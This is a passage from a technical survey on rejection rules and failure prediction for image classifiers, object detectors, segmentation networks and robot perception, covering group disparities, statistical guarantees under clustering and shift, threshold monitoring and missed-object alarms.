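Their remedy was to train the classifier to minimize its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Rejection then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, but this training requires group labels. Other remedies change the reject rule. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) sets a reject rate for each group. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) rejects predictions that seem unfair as well as uncertain ones.

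Changing the confidence score can also help, but not reliably. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared the logit margin with the maximum logit on three networks that match images to text. On Waterbirds, with a coverage target of 80%, the margin left the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. The maximum logit cut this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall selective risk by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the maximum logit raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one network, mixing random noise into the margin did at least as well as the maximum logit on both coverage gap and overall risk.

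Random rejection is a useful comparison because it treats all groups alike but detects no errors. Equal coverage is a questionable goal because, if a classifier makes more errors on one group, using a good score should lead to more rejections in that group. A developer therefore needs to look at each group's selective risk and coverage together.

### Guarantees for individuals and for named groups

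An average guarantee implies a weak limit for every group. If a group makes up a share p of the accepted predictions, its error rate can't exceed the overall limit divided by p. With an overall limit of 1%, the error rate of a group with a 5% share could be as high as 20%. To keep every group of that size within 1%, the overall limit would have to be 0.05%. At δ = 0.001, certifying 0.05% requires about 13,800 accepted predictions without an error, compared with 688 for 1%.

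Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use the same arithmetic for prediction intervals in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can do much better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of a given size.

A guarantee for each individual input is harder still. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a prediction is right. Suppose every input has a 5% chance of error. If no input occurs twice, the data would look the same as if a random 5% of inputs were certain to be errors and the rest were certain to be right. A confidence interval that is valid without assumptions must allow for both possibilities. By Barber's formula, a 95% interval for an input's chance of error must then be at least 50 percentage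 points long on average, however many examples the developer collects. Assuming that similar inputs have similar error rates allows shorter intervals, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Named groups are different because a developer can collect many examples of each. The developer lists the groups in advance, tests each one separately and divides δ among the tests. With ten groups, a 1% limit on the error rate and δ = 0.001 overall, each group needs at least 917 accepted predictions without an error. A random sample would need about 18,300 accepted predictions to include that many from a group that makes up 5% of them, so it is more efficient to collect extra examples from small groups. Each group can also have its own threshold if the system can tell which group an input belongs to.

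Such a list protects only the groups on it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for subgroups in which a chest X-ray classifier does unusually badly or well. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the subgroups it found, and one differed from the remaining films by 26 percentage points. Among groups defined by how the X-ray was taken, the one with the largest disparities differed by only 3 points in accuracy. Some of the variation may come from differences in how common the disease was. A developer who finds a weak subgroup this way needs new data to certify a limit for it, because the search selected that subgroup for its poor results on the original data.

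### Many frames, few scenes

Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second contains 18,000 frames. If a system accepts them all and makes no errors, the binomial bound with δ = 0.001 puts the error rate below 0.04%. But the bound assumes that the frames are independent, and neighboring frames are nearly identical.

Suppose the video consists of 60 independent ten-second scenes, all without an error. The upper bound on the share of scenes containing an error is then 10.9%, about 280 times as high. Certifying a bound of 1% would take 688 scenes without an error. The video may contain fewer than 60 independent scenes, since scenes from one drive share the same weather and camera.

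Frames within a scene aren't exact copies, so the video may be worth more than 60 independent observations. When estimating an average, survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With 300 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, the 18,000 frames are worth about 120 independent ones.

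The correlation between successive errors depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Mistakes caused by rain may be independent of each other, but those caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface will continue from frame to frame.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) adapt conformal prediction to grouped data in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. Their method requires groups to be interchangeable, and observations to be interchangeable within each group. It gives every group the same total weight, regardless of its size, and reserves an equal weight for the new group. With 60 held-out scenes as the groups, the reserved weight is 1/61, or 1.6%. Because this exceeds a target error rate of 1%, the method would have to return a set containing every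 possible answer to meet that target, and more frames per scene wouldn't help.

The survey *Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a simpler option, which is to draw one observation from each group and apply the ordinary method. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that many of the usual properties still hold approximately when the data are only weakly dependent.

### When the inputs change

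Suppose the small group in the first example grows from 5% to 30% of accepted predictions. Each prediction is as reliable as before, but selective risk rises from 1% to 3.5%. This is a simple case of covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs has changed. Separate guarantees for the two groups would still hold, as long as the mix of inputs within each group stayed the same.

Often the inputs themselves look different. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on a cancer-detection task with data from a new hospital. As the shift grew stronger, accuracy among accepted predictions fell further below the perfect-ordering curve. This doesn't prove that the ranking got worse, because the gap also tends to widen when a classifier becomes less accurate. Shin and Kim found more direct evidence in five ImageNet networks, whose softmax AUROC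 was 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points lower on shifted images.

Ranking inputs by confidence can work well within familiar inputs and within new ones, but less well when the two are mixed. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a network to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, then tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and another dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, the network was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on the others, so a single threshold accepted too many of the unfamiliar questions.

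Kamath and colleagues then trained a failure predictor on the network's right and wrong answers to questions from SQuAD and a third dataset. At 80% accuracy, it raised coverage from 48% to 56%, while a perfect ordering of the answers would have reached 75%. A predictor trained on SQuAD alone reached 54%, so most of the improvement didn't require examples from outside SQuAD. When all the test questions came from one source, the predictor and the softmax score did about equally well.

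### Reweighting the held-out examples

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can correct for this by giving each held-out example the weight

w(x) = (probability density of x among new inputs) / (its density among held-out inputs).

This is the density ratio. In the two-group example, it is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for the small group and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for the rest. The weighted error rate is then 3.5%, which is correct.

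The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few examples carry much of the weight. The effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 4,300 for 10,000 accepted examples with these weights. If new inputs include a kind that never occurs in the held-out data, the ratio is infinite and no weighting can correct the estimate. Reweighting also fails if the labels change, for example because a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease.

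*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* uses these weights to extend its guarantee to covariate shift. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from unlabeled new inputs, which is difficult for images or text. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping large weights makes the results less variable but generally introduces bias, and that a guarantee using estimated weights must also account for the estimation error.

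In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder certification becomes when the ratio has to be estimated. Their method either certifies both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage on the new inputs or refuses to certify. It certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings with the exact ratio, but only 8 with an estimated ratio and an allowance for the estimation error. Neither version issued a wrong certificate, whereas a plug-in method without such a guarantee significantly violated its limits in 662 settings. On a real task, moving from SQuAD to questions about news articles, the method certified nothing.

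*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) addresses drift over time by weighting held-out examples according to their relevance to the current input, so a developer could give recent examples more weight. Like standard conformal risk control, the method is better suited to controlling the silent failure rate than selective risk.

### Monitoring a threshold in use

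An operator can track coverage without labels, and a sudden change in it suggests that the inputs have changed. But the error rate can change while coverage stays steady. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. One label-free monitor raised occasional alarms unrelated to the amount of drift, and another never raised any. A monitor with immediate access to labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but when labels took months or years to arrive, as they may in mental health care, it raised none before the simulation ended.

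Some tools estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence while labels are missing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this works only if the confidence stays calibrated, and drift can destroy calibration.

A reject option also limits which errors a hospital can detect. If radiologists review only the rejected films, the hospital gets correct labels for those films and none for the accepted ones, where all the silent failures are. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a way to estimate a model's error at a new site when the inputs have shifted and past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. On intensive-care records, it was more accurate than methods that corrected for only one of these problems. Such corrections generally require every type of input to have some chance of being labeled. With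 a fixed threshold, accepted films have no chance of being labeled unless the hospital also reviews some of them at random.

Such an audit can be fairly small if the target is modest. If reviewers check 299 randomly chosen accepted predictions and find no errors, selective risk is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Repeating the check every week makes a false alarm more likely, so the alarm rule has to account for the whole monitoring period. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this for classifiers that screen for unsafe text. It estimates normal rates from the first 2,000 items, simulates 4,000 streams of 19,000 items at those rates, and chooses alarm thresholds that keep false alarms within a set limit. After a real alarm, the operator can withhold all predictions until there are enough new labels to certify another threshold.

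## Error prediction for detected objects and image segments

The methods so far assume that each input gets one prediction, which is either right or wrong. An object detector returns a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Both can be right about one part of an image and wrong about another, so these tasks need a different definition of an error.

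### When a box counts as wrong

Researchers compare a predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. The predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The boxes share 30 × 80 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,400 = 5,600, so the IoU is 0.43.

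A common rule accepts a box as correct if its IoU with a true object of the same class is at least 0.5. This box fails, so it is a false positive, and the pedestrian counts as missed unless another box passes. If the box's only flaw were being too far right, the IoU would be 3,000/5,000 = 0.6 and there would be no error.

| Error | Example | Is there an output to reject? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive | A box around a shadow, labeled "person" | Yes |
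| Class error | A well-placed box around a cyclist, labeled "car" | Yes, but the cyclist then has no box |
| Poor localization | A box around a pedestrian's legs only | Yes, but the pedestrian then has no box |
| Missed object | A pedestrian with no box | No |

Detectors already have a reject rule, because they propose many candidate boxes and discard those that score below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster and deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily. In classification, a rejected input goes to a fallback, but when a detector discards a box, the rest of the system usually treats that spot as empty, so rejecting a correct box creates a missed object.

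### MetaSeg: judging segments

Pixel-by-pixel uncertainty doesn't directly show whether a whole predicted car is real. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, introduced a method, later named MetaSeg, that judges whole segments:

1. Give each pixel its most probable class, and group connected pixels of the same class into segments.
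2. Compute two uncertainty values for each pixel, the entropy and the gap between the two largest probabilities.
3. Average both values over the segment, over its interior and over its boundary. The boundary gets its own average because pixels there are usually uncertain even when the segment is correct.
4. Add the segment's size, the ratio of its size to its boundary, and its average class probabilities.
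5. Use logistic regression to predict whether the segment overlaps a true object of its class at all, and linear regression to predict how much.

A false positive here is a predicted segment that doesn't overlap the ground truth at all, so a segment that covers only a sliver of a real car is not counted as one. The second regression predicts an adjusted IoU, which ignores parts of an object that other predicted segments of the same class already cover. For example, if a traffic light splits a tree into two predicted segments, the smaller one has a low ordinary IoU even though it is accurate, and the adjusted IoU corrects for this by ignoring the part of the tree that the larger one covers.

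Rottmann and colleagues tested the method on 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, using one strong and one weak segmentation network. R² is the share of the variation in overlap that the regression explains.

| | Strong network | Weak network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted segments | 45,194 | 42,261 |
| False positives among them | 11,331 | 17,671 |
| AUROC, average entropy alone | 0.779 | 0.767 |
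| AUROC, all features | 0.877 | 0.868 |
| R², average entropy alone | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| R², all features | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| False positives caught | 6,851 (60%) | 14,976 (85%) |

The last row uses the default threshold. The method detected a larger share of the weak network's errors, but the overall accuracies, 82% for the strong network and 79% for the weak one, imply that it also flagged about 25% of the weak network's good segments, compared with 11% of the strong network's. On brain tumor scans, the extra features raised AUROC from 0.867 to 0.919 for one network, but accuracy was only 89.4%, compared with 88.3% for calling every segment good.

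*UA-Net* (2026) adds a second model that marks misclassified regions, rather than whole segments, in images of coated nuclear fuel particles. It flagged thin bridges of material that the segmentation network had missed and a polishing mark it had mislabeled as part of a layer. It also flagged the borders between layers, which are ambiguous anyway. Its performance fell sharply at low thresholds, probably because errors were rare in its training data.

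### MetaDetect and gradient scores: judging boxes

A detector's output contains less information than a full map of pixel probabilities. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) recovers some of the missing information from the candidate boxes that non-maximum suppression deletes. If many candidates cluster around a box, an object is more likely to be there. For each surviving box, MetaDetect records the number of deleted candidates, the spread of their positions and scores, the box's size and shape, and its class probabilities, which gives 46 + C features for C classes. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, then predicts whether the box's IoU reaches 0.5, and a second model predicts the IoU itself.

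MetaDetect's gains depended on the detector. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, it raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.898 for YOLOv3 but only from 0.848 to 0.861 for Faster R-CNN, counting only boxes that scored at least 0.5. Its best AUROC, 0.9993, is weak evidence that it handles hard cases well, because that test included boxes with scores as low as one in a trillion. Most of the boxes were easy to dismiss, and the detector's own score already reached an AUROC of 0.9982.

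In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) treat a predicted box as the true label and calculate how strongly training on it would change the network's weights. The change tends to be small if the nearby candidate boxes agree with the prediction. The method summarizes the changes in the last layers with six statistics, including the largest value and the average, and gradient boosting turns these into a score. The calculation takes about as much computation as dropout sampling.

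The table gives AUROC for separating correct boxes from false positives with YOLOv3. Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs, and KITTI contains driving scenes.

| Source of the score | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector's own score | 0.898 | 0.838 | 0.965 |
| MetaDetect | 0.944 | 0.872 | 0.982 |
| Gradients | 0.946 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 0.953 | 0.896 | 0.976 |
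| All three combined | 0.965 | 0.916 | 0.986 |

Schubert and colleagues found that adding dropout to MetaDetect's features did not improve results, but they used only 10 runs and noticed that the outputs barely varied. In later experiments, adding dropout raised MetaDetect's AUROC on COCO from 0.872 to 0.909.

The KITTI test set had 2,000 images containing 1,152 pedestrians. Missing no more than 50 of them meant accepting about 1,200 false boxes with the detector's own score, 600 to 700 with learned scores based on gradients or dropout alone, and about 450 with the two combined. However, the detector's own score gave the fewest total errors, about 350, so the learned scores were better only if a missed pedestrian counts for more than a false box. At about 1,100 false boxes, the learned scores missed almost no pedestrians. The detector must therefore have proposed a box for nearly every pedestrian,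 and most misses occurred because the threshold removed those boxes.

A learned score can also change which boxes non-maximum suppression keeps, if it is used to rank them beforehand. Suppression can then keep a well-placed box over an overlapping box with a higher raw score. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) distinguishes this use from replacing the score after suppression, which can't restore a box that has already been deleted.

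Some of MetaDetect's confident "false positives" were real objects that nobody had labeled, so Schubert and colleagues hoped the method could find label errors. A later test gave this idea modest support. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), about 20% of MetaDetect's candidates on COCO were label errors, and it found 30% of all such errors. Its F1 score was 24.2%, compared with 23.6% for a baseline using the detector's score. On Cityscapes, MetaDetect did worse than that baseline.

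### Missed objects and lower thresholds

When a detector misses an object, it produces no box and no score for it, so these methods have nothing to reject. *TRIM* (2026), a study of laser-based detection for vehicles, points out that the planning software then gets no sign that anything is missing.

Missed objects are slightly easier to flag in segmentation than in object detection because every pixel has an output. A missed tumor consists of pixels labeled "healthy", and the network may be uncertain about them. But uncertainty is a weaker signal for missed objects than for false positives. In *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026), uncertainty was significantly better at identifying falsely reported lesions than missed ones.

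The simplest way to miss fewer objects is to lower the detection threshold. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) chooses the threshold with conformal risk control, which limits the expected value of a loss. One of the paper's losses is 1 if an image has fewer boxes than labeled objects, and 0 otherwise. With 2,500 held-out COCO images and a 2% limit, the detector DETR had to keep an average of 26.4 boxes per image. A more lenient loss, which measures how far the number of boxes falls short, required 18.9. COCO images contain about seven labeled objects on average, so most of these boxes are surplus.

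These losses count boxes without checking where they are. An image with two pedestrians and two boxes around trees has a loss of zero. A second stage therefore matches each labeled object to its nearest box, enlarges all boxes by a common margin and gives each box a set of possible labels. Its cost depends heavily on what "nearest" means. The table shows results for a joint 10% limit on localization and classification losses:

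| How the method matches objects to boxes | Average stretch in box width and height | Average labels per box, out of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By position | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| By class | 15.2 times | 1.0 |
| By a mix of both | 1.4 times | 8.7 |

The mix is the only usable option of the three, and a planner may not be able to tell from a set of nearly nine labels whether an obstacle is a person or a bench. Andéol and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't control false positives. The method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold falls, but precision can rise or fall.

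Detectors can raise far more false alarms on images that don't contain the target object. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that search for objects described in words. At a threshold of 0.25, one of them, GLIP, reported about 21 people per image in forest scenes without any people.

A threshold that works in clear weather may also fail in rain. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, found that a traffic-sign detector missed 25% of signs in normal Belgian test images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Lowering the rates for rain and fog to 25% would have required accepting every box the detector proposed.

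Another option is to make the system more sensitive and then filter out the extra false positives. *MetaFusion* (2019) does this for segmentation by dividing each class probability by how common the class is. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.70 for road and 0.10 for person, and that road makes up 35% of all pixels and people 1%. The results are 2 for road and 10 for person, so the method labels the pixel "person". A classifier like MetaSeg then removes the added segments that are probably false. *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (2022) gets its extra segments by using estimated distances to separate foreground objects from the background. This may reveal an object that the segmentation network didn't recognize, whereas MetaFusion's rule only works if the network gives the right class some probability.

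### Searching for traces of missed objects

Rahman and colleagues looked inside the detector. They noticed that a missed sign often still produces strong activity at its location in the network's internal feature maps. Their alarm works in three steps:

1. Find regions with strong activity where the detector reported no sign.
2. Record the highest activity in each of 4,640 feature channels within the region.
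3. Use a small network to decide whether the region contains a missed sign or only something that resembles one.

At a threshold that caught 80% of the failures, 90% of the alarms were correct on the Belgian images and 91% on German images that neither network had seen in training. Simulated fog on the Belgian images lowered the share to 76.5%. For a separate image classifier trained on the detector's rejected boxes, the share was only 49% in normal weather and 26% in fog.

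If these rates held for all missed signs, the results for 1,000 signs would be:

| | Missed by the detector | Caught by the alarm | Still missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal weather | 250 | 200 | 50 | 22 |
| Simulated fog | 600 | 480 | 120 | 147 |

The real figures are probably worse. The 80% covers only missed signs that activated a region in the feature map. The test images also averaged more than one sign each, while a car spends much of its time on roads without signs, where every alarm is false.

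*TRIM* summarizes the activity in a laser-based detector over a sequence of frames and predicts whether the detector is missing an object or will soon miss one. It worked better than an otherwise matching monitor that used single frames.

### Rejecting the whole image

A monitor can reject every image in which the detector has probably missed something, instead of locating the missed object. The developer first has to decide which images count as failures. *LFA* (2026) labels a frame as an error if any true object in it lacks a box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. Earlier monitors learned to predict the frame's average precision, a measure of overall detection quality, but because this is averaged over classes, it can stay high even when the detector misses a pedestrian.

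The stricter label leads to too many alarms in crowded scenes. If a frame contains ten objects and the detector has a 5% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, about 40% of frames count as errors, and even a perfect monitor would raise an alarm for all of them. Counting only objects that matter, such as people in the vehicle's path, would make the alarms rarer and more useful.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, 2026) focuses on people that the detector misses. Its monitor compares the detector's internal features with a large general-purpose vision model's description of the same image. The monitor learns to align the two on images that the detector handles well, and a large angle between them suggests that the detector may have failed. On COCO, rejecting the flagged images raised the share of people detected in the remaining images from 64.3% to 84.5%,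 at a false positive rate of 5%.

The 5% covers only images where the detector missed nobody, so it understates how much the monitor rejects. The rejected images must have contained at least 24% of all the people in the test set, even if the detector missed every person in them. A security camera operator might accept reviewing that many images, but a car can't stop for every rejected image.

### One confidence score for a whole scan

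Medical systems often need a single decision about a segmentation that consists of millions of pixels. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, by Zenk and colleagues, compares ways to make that decision on scans of brain tumors, hearts, prostates, Covid-19 lesions and kidney tumors. It measures error as 1 minus the Dice score. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, which is 4,800/8,000 = 0.6 for the pedestrian boxes above.

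The usual shortcut is to average the uncertainty over all pixels, but large organs have long boundaries, and boundaries are uncertain even in good segmentations. In a scan slice of a million pixels, a correctly outlined organ with 20,000 boundary pixels at an entropy of 0.3 adds 0.006 to the average. A false lesion of 500 pixels at an entropy of 0.6 adds only 0.0003, so the harmless boundary uncertainty raises the average 20 times as much as the error does.

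The benchmark tested several alternatives:

| Method | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all pixels | Averages the entropy | Usually among the worst |
| Without boundaries | Ignores a strip 4 pixels wide around each boundary | Sometimes slightly better than the average |
| Least confident patch | Uses the most uncertain small block | Sometimes slightly better than the average |
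| Regression forest | Predicts the Dice score from summaries of the uncertainty map | Better on most datasets, very poor on prostates |
| Quality regression | A network predicts the Dice score from the scan and its segmentation | Often third overall, worse on Covid-19 and prostates |
| Pairwise Dice | Averages the overlap between the segmentations of several networks | Best overall |

Pairwise Dice with five networks compares ten pairs of segmentations. It ignores the pixel probabilities and measures only how much the segmentations overlap, so a small disagreement along a boundary lowers the score only slightly. The version that used dropout runs of one network instead of an ensemble was a close second. The regression forest may have failed on prostates because only 26 scans were available for training and validation. Five simple features, such as the size of the segmented object and its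 number of separate pieces, worked as well as or better than a much larger standard set.

The kidney data are the most relevant to in-distribution errors because the test scans came from the same source as the training scans. On these scans, replacing a single network's average entropy with an ensemble's pairwise Dice lowered AURC by more than 0.1, which means that the Dice score of accepted segmentations, averaged over all thresholds, rose by more than 0.1. Part of this gain comes from the ensemble's better segmentations. The ranking of methods stayed similar when the researchers measured error by the distance between outlines instead of by Dice, which suggests that pairwise Dice did not do well only because the error measure was also based on Dice.

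Networks can agree on a wrong segmentation. In one kidney scan, all five networks wrongly outlined an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys, so the agreement score was high and the failure would have gone undetected. A novelty detector based on Mahalanobis distance ranked first on most datasets at recognizing unfamiliar scans, but it was not among the best at finding bad segmentations.

### What a planner or a clinician can use

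An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it, and the possible actions differ by level:

| Level of the alarm | Driving system | Clinician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel | Little direct use | See which part of an outline to correct |
| Segment or box | Treat one obstacle with more caution | Check one reported lesion |
| Region without an output | Search the region again | Look there for a missed lesion |
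| Whole image | Slow down or hand over control | Redo or correct the segmentation |

Zenk and colleagues favor predicting errors at the image level because later steps, such as measuring a tumor or planning radiotherapy, use the whole segmentation. Once a clinician decides to correct a scan, the pixel map can show where to start. For a task such as counting lesions, alarms for individual lesions would save more work.

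A planner mostly needs alarms for individual objects, with their class and position. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. Stopping for every detected object would be too conservative. An image-level alarm has the same problem because it doesn't identify the object or its location.

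The planner also uses information from more than one frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software keeps tracking the vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. One missed frame is therefore harmless in this scenario, but a run of misses in the car's path is dangerous, and a frame-level error rate does not distinguish between them.

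Tracking doesn't help with an object the detector has never found. When a box is doubtful, it is better for the planner to keep it, slow down and wait for the next frames than to delete it. This causes a short delay if the box is a false positive, but it avoids discarding a real pedestrian.

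## Failure prediction in robot and vehicle perception

A planner can slow the vehicle almost immediately when a bounding box is uncertain, but a driver who is reading email needs much longer to take over. Some monitors for robots and vehicles are therefore designed to raise an alarm before a failure occurs. Roboticists use the term "introspection" for predicting, from sensor data or a model's internal activations, that perception or control is about to fail.

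Most of these monitors are failure predictors, so they need examples of failures. The labels can come from annotated images, a second sensor, earlier visits to the same place, or a human driver who takes the wheel.

### Labels from annotated images

Developers can run a finished vision system on annotated images and mark where it was wrong. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang et al., 2014) uses such failures to train a separate alarm, which predicts from the input image alone whether the system will fail. The alarm needs no access to the system and can run before it.

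Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, used an object detector's internal features to flag its failures. They trained the detector to find cars and people on 60% of the images from KITTI or from BDD, another driving dataset, then ran it on a further 20%. They labeled the frames with the lowest average precision as failures and trained a small classifier to recognize them from the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last feature layer. They tested the classifier on the remaining 20%.

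Rahman and colleagues also tried simpler signals, including the number of boxes the detector found. They expected crowded frames to be harder, but this signal had an AUROC as low as 0.110, so the frames with few boxes were the bad ones. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.110 into 0.890, which makes the box count a serious competitor:

| Dataset and detector | Internal features | Box count, reversed |
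| --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI, smaller network | 0.902 | 0.872 |
| KITTI, larger network | 0.846 | 0.890 |
| BDD, smaller network | 0.820 | 0.632 |
| BDD, larger network | 0.795 | 0.637 |

The internal features were clearly worth having on BDD, but not on KITTI.

The alarm caught 52% to 66% of the bad frames when all the images came from one dataset, and 79% to 82% when the test images came from the other. The higher rates don't show that it worked better on unfamiliar roads, because it may also have gone off on more good frames. For the larger network trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, the alarm caught 81% of the bad frames, but its AUROC was only 0.587. If loosening the threshold brings diminishing returns, as it usually does, an AUROC this low means the alarm also went off on at least 64% of the good frames.

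Rahman and colleagues also used a measure from Zhang and colleagues that gives a system 1 point for a correct decision, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for withholding one. Under this scoring, withholding a decision scores better on average only when the chance of error exceeds two-thirds, a threshold far too lenient for a car.

A follow-up, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), reports much better results across datasets. Its monitor predicts average performance over a window of several frames. With false alarms on 5% of the good cases, the monitor caught 87.5% to 95.3% of the failures, while the better of two baselines caught 22.8% to 70.8%.

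Later monitors target missed objects directly. *LFA* combines features from several layers of the detector, whereas earlier monitors by Yatbaz and colleagues used only the last layer. On BDD100K, the full version of BDD, it failed to flag 3.1% of the frames in which one detector missed an object. Its F1 score implies that about 31% of its alarms were false.

On KITTI with the detector DETR, *LFA* ranked frames better than a last-layer monitor (0.912 against 0.891) but missed 21% of the error frames, while the last-layer monitor missed 6%. The paper attributes this to error frames being rare, but the last-layer monitor's F1 score, error detection rate and AUROC are consistent with each other only if most frames contained an error.

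### A lidar monitor from training data to false alarms

*TRIM* monitors CenterPoint, a detector that uses laser scans, on 20-second driving scenes from nuScenes, which have two annotated frames per second. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses a road user within 50 meters ahead and 5.5 meters to either side. The detector misses a road user if it predicts no box of the right class with its center within 3 meters of the true box's center.

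The training data consists of 560 scenes with 22,507 frames, including 3,040 errors. Another 140 scenes served to choose the settings, and 150 more formed the test set. The best version of the monitor works in three steps:

1. Take 384 feature channels from two early stages of the detector.
2. Summarize each channel by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame.
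3. Feed the summaries of four successive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to a small network that outputs the probability of an error.

Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using a single frame. The table shows its results as counts for the 918 error frames and 5,101 other frames in the test set.

| Error detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors overlooked | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
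| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 184 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 46 | 3,872 | 18% |

At the 80% setting, the alarm would be on for about 27 of the 50 minutes of driving. Errors would still occur in 6.8% of the frames without an alarm, compared with 15.3% of all frames. This would reduce risk, but no car could hand over control that often.

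*TRIM* also tests a version trained on features from three stages to predict errors in later frames. Its AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. A detector that misses a pedestrian now will often still miss the same pedestrian a second later, and *TRIM* acknowledges that such persistent errors may contribute to the scores for later frames. A stricter test of early prediction would count only errors that had not yet begun when the alarm went off.

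### Labels from a second sensor or an earlier visit

A second sensor can replace human annotation. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) flew a small drone through a forest using distances estimated from a single forward camera. On the flights that collected training data, the drone also carried a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. Each image's label was the share of possible flight paths that the single-camera system correctly judged to be clear or blocked, taking the stereo system's judgment as the truth. This produced 60,000 labeled images without human annotation.

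The monitor uses the current image from the drone's single camera and the motion between recent frames. When its failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways, up or down without rotating for three seconds to get a better view. With the monitor, the drone flew about 1,000 meters on average before the pilot had to intervene. The number of false alarms during the flights is unknown because there was no stereo reference to check them against. Some alarms occurred over open ground, which was unfamiliar but had few trees to hit.

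*IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) trains a network to recognize image patches where a robot's stereo vision is unreliable. To label the training data, it compares the plans the robot would make from stereo vision with those it would make from a more reliable depth sensor. Where the plans differ, it labels the corresponding patches as unreliable. The trained network uses only the stereo camera's images, so the robot needs the depth sensor only while collecting training data.

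A robot that repeatedly travels the same routes, such as a delivery robot, can also record where its perception did badly. According to Rahman and colleagues, Gurău and colleagues (2018) use a probabilistic model to predict perception performance from past experience at the same location. This method can't predict performance at a place the robot has never visited, and its predictions may be wrong in rain if the record was made on dry days.

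### Labels from human drivers

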